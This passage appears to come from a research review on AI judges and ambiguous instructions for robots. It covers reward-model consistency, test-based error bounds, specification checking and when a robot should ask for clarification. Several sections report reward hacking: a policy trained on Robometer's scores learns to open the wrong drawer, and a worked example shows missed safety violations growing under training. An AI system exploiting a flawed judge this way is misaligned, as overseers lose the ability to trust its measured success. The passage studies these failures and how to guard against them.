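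| Model | Synonyms | New sentence structure | Goal described instead of action, or the reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 15.3% | 20.4% | 30.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.1% | 14.4% | 16.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 48.3% | 56.3% | 60.7% |
| RoboReward-4B | 3.4% | 7.2% | 8.6% |

Each trajectory had about nine rewordings, and a single score that differed from the rest was enough to count as a contradiction. GPT-5.1 switched between failure and success on 4% to 10% of rewordings. Some of those switches may be random variation, which the measure does not subtract. RoboReward-4B, a small model trained specifically to score robot trajectories, was more consistent and more accurate than all the general models.

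The result depends on the rewordings keeping the original meaning. The researchers used three language models to check each rewording and discarded it if any model flagged a difference in meaning. In a sample of 210 rewordings, this removed 24 of the 25 that at least one of two human readers had flagged, along with 17 that neither reader had flagged.

### What a clean record shows

Suppose a judge passes every one of *n* tests. If its true error rate is *p*, the chance of a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual upper bound is the error rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

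p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for assessing AI systems, gives the exact figures: 29 clean tests put the error rate below 10% with 95% confidence, 299 put it below 1%, and 2,995 put it below 0.1%. After 299 clean tests, a robot that sets down 20 pans a day could still average up to one wrong judgement every five days. A single error in 300 tests raises the bound from 1% to about 1.6%.

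The bound applies only to the kinds of case tested. If 300 test cases include three violations and the judge catches all three, the upper bound on its rate of missed violations is 63%, because only the three violations count towards *n*. A tester who wants to measure missed violations therefore has to collect violations deliberately.

The tests must also be independent and resemble the cases the robot will encounter. Three hundred rewordings of one case are much closer to one test than to 300. Suppose the judge is always right when the camera can see the mat and wrong half the time when a towel covers it. If every test shows an uncovered mat, the judge will make no errors in testing, but it will be wrong 5% of the time in a kitchen where a towel covers the mat 10% of the time.

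Reusing tests causes a similar problem. If an engineer repairs the judge until it passes a set of cases, passing them is no longer evidence about new ones. Careless labels can also hide the judge's errors, since a cook who approves 300 pictures without looking closely produces a clean record. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, uses the same 3/n rule but first considers how thoroughly anyone looked for harm.

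### When a policy learns from the judgement

The bound fails more badly when a policy learns from the judge's verdicts. Training makes highly scored behaviour more common, including behaviour the judge scores highly by mistake, so the judge gets a growing share of its cases wrong.

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, measured this with Robometer, a model that watches a robot and estimates the probability that it has done what the instruction asked. A robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, and a policy practised the task in simulation with Robometer's estimates as its reward. For comparison, other copies of the policy learned from the simulator's own record of how far the drawer had opened. The researchers then ran the policies on a real robot arm, with 120 trials for each row:

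| Reward used in training | Success, simulated | Wrong drawer, simulated | Success, real arm | Wrong drawer, real arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before this training) | 17.2% | 14.1% | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Simulator's record | 31.1% | 15.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Robometer, other drawers put back | 31.3% | 16.0% | 18.3% | 10.8% |

Training on Robometer's estimates raised the robot's success rate at its task but also made it more likely to open the wrong drawer. An engineer who watched only the success rate would have seen only the improvement. Training on estimates from a second model, RoboReward-8B, had much the same effect.

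Robometer also had high overall accuracy, scoring a random success above a random failure 85% of the time, but most failures achieved very little and were easy to recognise. When the failures were attempts that opened the wrong drawer, the figure was 54%, barely better than chance. Luo and colleagues also ran what amounts to a contrast test by changing the instruction to name the upper drawer. Robometer still gave higher scores to attempts that opened the middle one, so its scores reflected the action but not which drawer the instruction named.

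The mathematics explains why such errors grow. Assume that training maximises the reward, minus a penalty for straying from the original policy. The best policy then multiplies the probability of each trajectory τ by

e^(r(τ)/β)

and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Here r(τ) is the reward, and a smaller β means a weaker penalty. When the penalty is strong, an outcome becomes more common if its average reward is above the average for all trajectories. Opening the wrong drawer averaged 0.61 and success 0.64, but the average over all attempts was only 0.32, so both increased.

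The same formula shows how a judge that passes its tests can still miss many violations after the robot is trained. Suppose an untrained kitchen robot puts a hot pan on the plastic mat in 0.5% of trajectories while its own arm hides the mat from the camera, so that the judge misses the violation. A judge with this fault has a 22% chance of passing 300 random tests. Because the shortcut saves time, these trajectories earn a reward of 1, while all others earn 0.5. With the judge unchanged, training raises the share of trajectories with a missed violation from 0.5% to 43% at β = 0.1, or to 99% at β = 0.05.

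Real training follows the formula only roughly, and it amplifies an error only if the error raises the reward. False alarms, for example, made Lou and colleagues' agents more cautious. The drawer experiments concern judgements of success rather than violation, although training should push a policy towards a false "safe" in the same way as a false "success". In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), a policy that learned only from a general vision-language model's scores collected more and more reward on an assembly task without ever completing it. False verdicts can also be obvious. *RoboReward* (2026) describes Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 giving full marks to a robot that was still holding a toy monkey above a towel.

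Luo and colleagues propose a check to run before training. An engineer runs the untrained policy, labels the outcomes, and compares the average reward for acting on the wrong object with the average for the outcomes that this error could replace. If the first is higher, training will probably make the error more common. The check was correct in all nine of their studies, and in seven they made the prediction before training. In one study, a robot had to stack a red cube and avoid a similar one. The check predicted that the error would become more common, and the rate of stacking the wrong cube rose from 20% to 69%. The check requires between 120 and 512 labelled runs, compared with 5,040 runs in a single round of training.

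The last row of the drawer table shows the result of their repair. After each attempt, the simulator returns every object not named in the instruction to its original place, and Robometer scores the new picture. Opening the wrong drawer then earns no reward. This repair would not work for the cook's rule, because that rule names the mat. The more general lesson for a safety judge is to label a new sample of cases after training, without the judge's help, because the old bound no longer applies.

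### How well people check specifications

Scenario tests rely on the person who gave the constraint to do the checking, and people do this badly when they have to read the specification and imagine its consequences.

Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, gave 62 people rules in signal temporal logic for a robot playing capture the flag on a grid. For each of 30 rules, participants had to say whether every plan that obeyed it would win, some would lose, or no plan could obey it. They were right 45% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. Presenting the rules as indented English or as a decision tree made no significant difference. Participants were usually right about rules that guaranteed a win and usually wrong about rules that permitted a loss, and they were almost as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones. For a safety condition, a bias towards judging that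 rules guarantee success is more dangerous than the opposite bias, because it leads people to approve rules that allow harm.

Making people work through examples did not help much. In *STL* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up with 55 participants, some had to draw trajectories before answering. To call a rule valid, they had to draw three trajectories that obeyed it and won, and to call it invalid, one that obeyed it and lost. They scored 66%, or 67% if a program told them when a trajectory broke the rule. A group that drew nothing scored 62%, and guessing would give 50%. The differences between the groups were not significant. Drawing took about twice as long, and without feedback a third of the trajectories did not obey the rule. The hard part seems to be finding the one trajectory that reveals a problem, and the researchers suggest having software find it.

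People may convey what they want more completely by demonstrating it than by describing it. In *Inference of Human-derived Specifications of Object Placement via Demonstration*, Cuellar, Siu and Shah (2025) showed 35 people eight packed boxes that followed 12 hidden rules, such as which coloured objects had to touch. Participants packed eight boxes in the same style, described the pattern in English, and then wrote it in a simple formal language. A program that examined only their boxes recovered each rule for at least 74% of participants. Three of the rules appeared in just 3% of the English descriptions. Some participants wrote that objects "clustered" around a corner, which for some meant touching the walls and for others only being nearby.

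Participants could have reproduced some of the rules by copying the pictures, without intending them as rules. But when they later saw one box packed according to the program's version and one packed according to their own formal version, they mostly agreed that the first matched their pattern and disagreed that the second did. Safety conditions are harder to demonstrate because showing a violation can damage something, such as by melting a mat, so it is more practical to show people trajectories and ask them to judge each one.

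Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, build a method on such verdicts. Their program keeps every formula, up to a certain size, that fits the answers so far. It then looks for a trajectory on which its current best formula and another candidate give different results, and asks the user whether that trajectory is acceptable. In one example, a delivery robot must deliver each object before picking up the next. The sequence "pick up, pick up, deliver" breaks this rule but satisfies a looser one, and the user can reject it without seeing either formula. Across 36 target formulas, when the program compared all the candidates, it found the right one every time. After the initial examples, it needed an average of 6.2 questions when a trajectory could be any sequence of events, and 2.5 when it had to be possible in a particular environment.

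A simulated user answered those questions and never misjudged a trajectory. A real cook might, and one wrong answer would permanently remove the intended formula from the list. *CEDAR* (2026) gives the same warning. In that study, one of the researchers taught a system rules such as "mining only at night" with four to eight corrections each. Roy and Huang's method also requires a yes or no answer, so a case that the cook would leave open becomes a firm part of the rule.

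Human checking also misses errors that other methods find. In *AuXSpec* (2026), which concerns specifications for computer programs, human reviewers and attempts at mathematical proof together found specification errors in 14 of 300 test problems. Both methods found the error in only three of the 14.

### What probes add

Engineers can also probe a model's internals for signs that it has understood a rule. But a probe can find information that the model does not use. This happened with the word "not" in OpenVLA, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns of the problem more generally.

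An accurate probe is not enough to show even that a model has learned to represent something. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, trained probes to recover an object's two coordinates from a simulated network. With about 100 internal units, the probes did as well on a network with random, untrained connections as on a trained one, because a large enough mixture of random features contains almost anything. A better test was to measure how much of the network's activity the coordinates could explain. With 1,024 units, they explained about 20% in the random network and 99% in one trained with a penalty on large weights. A low figure does not mean that the information is useless, though, because a weak signal for "never" could still decide a verdict.

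Probes can also pick up superficial cues. A probe trained to distinguish the cook's rule with "never" from the same rule without it may be detecting the word or the length of the sentence. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) reports that probes can detect errors that a model's stated confidence does not reveal. It guards against superficial cues by testing its probes on types of error left out of their training. For the cook's rule, an engineer could train the probe on "never" and "do not" and test it on "keep off".

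A probe cannot replace the scenario tests, because it doesn't measure what the cook wants. It is most useful after the judge has failed a contrast test. If no probe can find the difference between "never" and "always" in the model's activity, the model has probably lost it early on, and an engineer might try a different encoder. If a probe does find it, the next step is to change that part of the activity directly and see whether the verdict changes. If the verdict changes, the model can use the information, but the signal may be too weak.

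## Acting when more than one reading remains

The cook can answer test questions before the robot starts work. Even so, the robot may still have two readings of "Never put the pan on the mat while it is hot" when it is holding a hot pan and has to put it somewhere. It can follow the most likely reading, obey every reading, weigh the readings by probability and harm, or ask the cook.

### What each choice costs

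Suppose the pan is at 180 °C and the nearest free surface is the cool plastic mat. The robot's software tends to link a pronoun to the nearest noun, so it gives the mat reading a probability of 0.8 and the pan reading, which the cook intended, only 0.2. If the cook meant the pan, putting it on the mat causes a burn, which counts as a loss of 100. Carrying the pan to a metal rack across the room satisfies both readings, but the detour counts as a loss of 1. Asking the cook a question counts as a loss of 0.5 because it interrupts the cook.

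Let P(r) be the probability that the speaker meant reading r, C(a, r) the loss from taking action a if the speaker meant r, and q the loss from asking a question.

| Rule | What the robot minimises | What it does | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the likeliest reading | C(a, r) for the r with the highest P(r) | puts the pan on the mat | 0.2 × 100 = 20 |
| Obey every reading | cost, among actions that no reading forbids | takes the detour | 1 |
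| Weigh the readings | Σ P(r) C(a, r) | takes the detour | 1 |
| Ask, then act | q + Σ P(r) × (lowest C(a, r)) | asks, and takes the detour only if the cook meant the pan | 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.7 |

More generally, if the pan reading has probability p, the expected loss is 100p for using the mat, 1 for the detour and 0.5 + p for asking. Asking has the lowest expected loss when p is between about 0.5% and 50%. Above 50%, the detour is best, because the cook would probably answer "the pan" and the robot would have to take the detour anyway.

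These limits depend on how severe the harm is. If a burn had a harm score of 1,000, asking would be worthwhile from a probability of about 0.05%, but if the score were 2, asking would never be better than both alternatives. For this reason, in *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) object to rules that tell an agent to ask whenever its confidence falls below a fixed level.

The calculation leaves out repeated use and wrong answers. A constraint applies many times, so if a robot moves 20 pans a day, one question could save it up to 20 detours. But people sometimes answer wrongly, and in the example, the detour becomes better than asking once the cook gives the wrong answer more than about 1.5% of the time. Terashima, Yano and Tamukoh (2026), in *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions Based on Information Gain*, therefore choose questions partly by how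 easy they are to answer. Their system identified the right object in 88.5% of cases on a set of 120 scenes.

### Following the likeliest reading on a real robot

*Planning with Uncertain Specifications (PUnS)* (Shah, Li and Shah, 2019) compared rules of this kind on a robot arm that set a dinner table. The robot had to place eight objects, and the dinner plate, small plate and bowl had to go down in that order. From 30 human demonstrations, a program derived 25 candidate formulas in temporal logic and assigned each a probability. The correct formula had the fourth-highest probability.

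The robot broke the ordering rule in 8 of 20 runs when it followed the most likely formula, and in none when it weighed all 25 formulas by probability. In 20,000 simulated runs, the first approach produced 10,080 violations and the second produced 3.

Shah and colleagues also tried keeping only the most likely formulas, adding them until their combined probability reached a set level. At a level of 70%, this left three formulas and excluded the correct one, yet the robot broke the rule in only 13 of 20,000 simulated runs. Presumably the three formulas together still required the right order. Obeying several readings can therefore prevent violations even when the correct one is left out, as long as the others overlap with it.

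### Readings that exclude each other

Sometimes no action satisfies every reading. Suppose a valve was 30% open at the start of a shift, an operator later opened it to 80%, and someone then closed it. A supervisor now tells a robot to "return the valve to its earlier position". This could mean 80%, the position just before the valve was closed, or 30%, the position at the start of the shift. A compromise of 55% satisfies neither reading, and nor does leaving the valve closed.

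The robot then has to choose a reading or ask. If the readings have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 and putting the valve in the wrong position carries a loss of 100, acting on the more likely reading has an expected loss of 20. Asking is much better if it carries a loss of only 0.5. If nobody is there to answer, leaving the valve closed may be the safest choice even though it disobeys the instruction.

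Counting how many readings an action satisfies is a poor way to choose an action. In one of Shah and colleagues' simulated examples, a formula with a probability of 0.8 required the agent to visit a place that two other formulas, with probabilities of 0.15 and 0.05, required it to avoid. An agent that satisfied as many formulas as possible avoided the place. Weighting the formulas by probability made the agent visit it, but this method treats every violation as equally bad. If visiting the place could start a fire, a 20% chance that the user forbade it would matter far more than its weight in the calculation.

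Even readings that do not conflict directly can together rule out every action. If each reading independently forbids a tenth of the available actions, 20 readings leave about 12% of them and 50 leave about 0.5%. Real readings overlap, so the options would shrink more slowly, but a robot that takes every far-fetched reading seriously may end up standing still. Dropping unlikely readings helps, but it carries some risk. If a reading has a probability of 4% and ignoring it could cause a burn counted as a loss of 100, the expected loss is 4, which is more than the loss from taking the detour.

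### KnowNo and the robots that followed

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced KnowNo, an early and influential method for deciding when a robot should ask for help. A language model proposes four possible next steps, and the program adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The program letters the options as in a multiple-choice test and asks the model which is correct. The probability the model gives each letter serves as its confidence in that option. Conformal prediction, the method that SCP-NL2TL uses to withhold doubtful formulas, sets a confidence threshold from 400 scenarios with known answers. If only one option passes, the robot carries it out, and if several pass, it asks a person to choose.

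Some of the tests resembled the cook's problem. A person might mention an apple and a bottle of water, say "it is rotten", and ask the robot to dispose of it. Another instruction was to put "the bowl" in the microwave when one bowl was plastic and the other metal. With KnowNo, the robot asked for help in 67% of runs in this kitchen and chose a correct plan in 87%, compared with 62% without help. In a food-sorting task with several steps, correct plans rose from 41% to 76%, but the robot asked for help in 92% of runs.

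The gains are large, though the robot interrupted someone nearly every time it sorted food and still planned wrongly in about a quarter of runs. Ren and colleagues accepted that error rate when they set the target success rate at 75%, and a higher target would have required more questions. The guarantee also assumes that the robot's written description of the scene is correct and that the person answers faithfully.

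*AmbiK* (Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues, 2025) showed a weakness in the confidence scores on harder kitchen tasks. It contains 1,000 pairs of instructions, one ambiguous and one clear, such as "a mug" and "a ceramic mug" in a kitchen with several mugs. KnowNo and two related methods usually asked about either nearly everything or nearly nothing. With GPT-4, KnowNo kept more options for the ambiguous instruction than for the clear one in only 16% of pairs. The GPT models put most of their probability on one option, so their scores gave the threshold little basis for separating ambiguous instructions from clear ones. All the models tested are now old.

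Newer methods estimate how much asking a question would help. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026), a language model lists what the user might want and weights each possibility. The system simulates the user's answer to a question, estimates how much better it could then act, and asks only if the improvement outweighs the burden of asking. This is the last row of the cost table, with estimates instead of known numbers.

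Asking more questions did not lead to better results on simulated cooking tasks with hidden preferences, such as "use non-dairy milk". The system satisfied 56% to 59% of preferences, while a model fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many. An agent that always asked also did worse than the system, by about six points. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also tested ordinary reasoning models on ambiguous factual questions, and these models asked for less clarification when set to a higher reasoning effort. GPT-5.4 behaved similarly in Yeke and colleagues' tests of robot planners. A language model played the user in the cooking and factual tests, and real users may be less patient and less consistent.

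### Whether a question was needed, and whether success was luck

An agent that always asks would ask about every underspecified instruction, so researchers also measure whether the agent asks at the right times. *CLEAT* (2026) reports an agent that asked for clarification on 85.6% of underspecified instructions and decided correctly whether to ask for about 84% of all instructions, including clear ones.

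An agent may also ask about a real ambiguity that doesn't affect what it should do. *CONTRA* (2026), a method for coding agents, writes programs for different possible answers to a question and keeps the question only if the programs behave differently. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) scores each missing fact by how much worse the agent's plan would be without it. By either standard, the robot should not ask which mat the cook means when the pan it is holding is cold.

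A model can complete a task successfully without noticing that the request was ambiguous. *EgoUseBench* (2026) examined 23 successful runs in which the model Terra had to select an item on a website. In 20 of them, at least two items still fitted the request when Terra chose, and it had not received an answer that settled which one was meant. *AgentAbstain* (2026) uses the term "safety-by-luck" for a related pattern, in which a model misses the ambiguity and happens to choose the less harmful reading. In another test from that benchmark, Gemini 3 Flash received the garbled request "Find the email from about Noah Patel's birth details". Several emails fitted, but the model forwarded one and saved a record without asking.

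### Treating the instruction as evidence

An agent can sometimes work out what a speaker wants without asking. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats a stated objective as evidence about the intended one. In its example, a designer rewards a robot for reaching a target quickly and staying off the grass, but forgets that the robot might meet lava. A robot that takes the reward literally may drive through it. But the reward is no evidence that lava is safe, because the designer was thinking of a place without lava and would have written the same reward whether or not she cared about lava.

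In symbols, if w̃ is the stated objective and w a possible intended one,

P(w given w̃) ∝ P(w̃ given w) × P(w)

The first factor on the right increases with how well w̃ would have worked in the designer's intended environment for someone who wanted w. The robot then chooses the trajectory with the best worst-case result across the plausible objectives.

The same reasoning applies to the cook. Suppose the cook forbade hot pans on the mat when the worktop was steel, and has since installed a wooden one. The robot thinks it equally likely that the cook wants to protect only the mat or anything that heat can damage. In the old kitchen, the cook would have given the same rule either way, so both possibilities stay at 0.5 and the robot should keep hot pans off the wood. If the wooden worktop had been there all along, a cook who cared about it would probably have mentioned it. If such a cook would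 leave it out one time in ten, the probability of the broader aim falls to

(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.09

In simulation, a robot using the method avoided lava much better than one that took its stated objective literally, although it had more trouble when it first had to classify the terrain. Its caution also makes it avoid unfamiliar things that are good, such as a giant pot of gold in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example. The inference also fails if the true objective, or something close to it, is missing from the robot's list.

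Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives*, tested the idea on software agents. In one task, payments in an online shop often time out, and the user asks for a module that retries them. The logs show that most of the timed-out payments went through, so a simple retry would charge customers twice. Across 64 tasks, the success rates of eight leading models fell by 53 to 67 percentage points when the instruction left out requirements that the models could have found in the project.

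Agents told to treat the instruction as evidence met a share of requirements 16 to 34 percentage points higher than agents told to follow it literally. Part of that gap arose because the literal version forbade agents to infer anything. In 21 of 100 failed runs that Liu and colleagues examined, the agent never fixed a problem that a test it ran had shown.

This approach could weaken a prohibition, because an agent that treats "never" as mere evidence might conclude that the cook would not mind one exception. Planning for the worst plausible reading prevents this only if the agent still counts the literal reading as plausible.

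### When the system is confident and wrong

Most of these methods trigger a question only when the system is uncertain, but it may make a semantic error without being uncertain. If the robot gives the pan reading a probability of 0.001 instead of 0.2, it calculates an expected loss of 0.1 for putting the pan on the mat, which is less than the 0.5 for asking a question. It therefore follows its decision rule correctly and burns the mat without asking.

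OpenVLA failed in this way, since a monitor of its uncertainty seldom raised an alarm when it carried out forbidden tasks.

Language models can also be too confident about ambiguous sentences. Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, took 539 clear questions and removed details needed to answer them. They tested 16 measures of uncertainty on five models. Adding the ambiguous questions to the clear ones made every measure worse at identifying unreliable answers. The best fell from 0.64 to 0.43, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The models tended to settle on one reading and often gave the same answer when asked again, so checking for consistency did not reliably reveal the ambiguity. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), the spread of a model's stated beliefs was only slightly better than chance at predicting when it would place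 the wrong piece.

Models can also fail to ask about ambiguity that they are able to recognise. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) found that models could often recognise a question as ambiguous when asked to judge it, but rarely asked for clarification when simply given the question. Prompting or training may fix this because the model already has the information it needs, but neither would help a model that has lost the word "never" from a safety condition.

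Conformal prediction does not solve the problem either, because it only moves the threshold. Suppose the target is 85% and the model gives the intended option almost no probability in 20% of the calibration cases. The threshold must then drop so low that nearly every option passes, and the robot asks all the time. If this happens in only 10% of cases, the threshold can stay high, and the robot gets those cases wrong without asking, which the 15% error allowance permits. This may partly explain why the methods in Ivanova and colleagues' kitchens asked either almost always or almost never.

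A better safeguard is to use the system's measured error rate instead of its stated confidence. If tests show that its confident readings are wrong 2% of the time, using the mat has an expected loss of 2, compared with about 0.52 for asking. The robot should then ask, however sure it is. It cannot ask before every movement, since, as *Multimodal Embodied Agents* (2026) points out, constant requests for help defeat the purpose of an autonomous agent. The survey suggests considering how easily the agent could undo the action. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' system likewise asked less when users could correct it afterwards, but here a correction would come too late to save a melted mat.

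A question that repeats the unclear "it" can leave the misreading unnoticed, as can a formula translated back into English. "May I put this hot pan on the cool plastic mat?" describes the action itself, so the cook can catch the mistake even if the robot never considered the intended reading. The robot only needs to know that hot metal melts plastic to recognize when to ask, even if it has misread the sentence.
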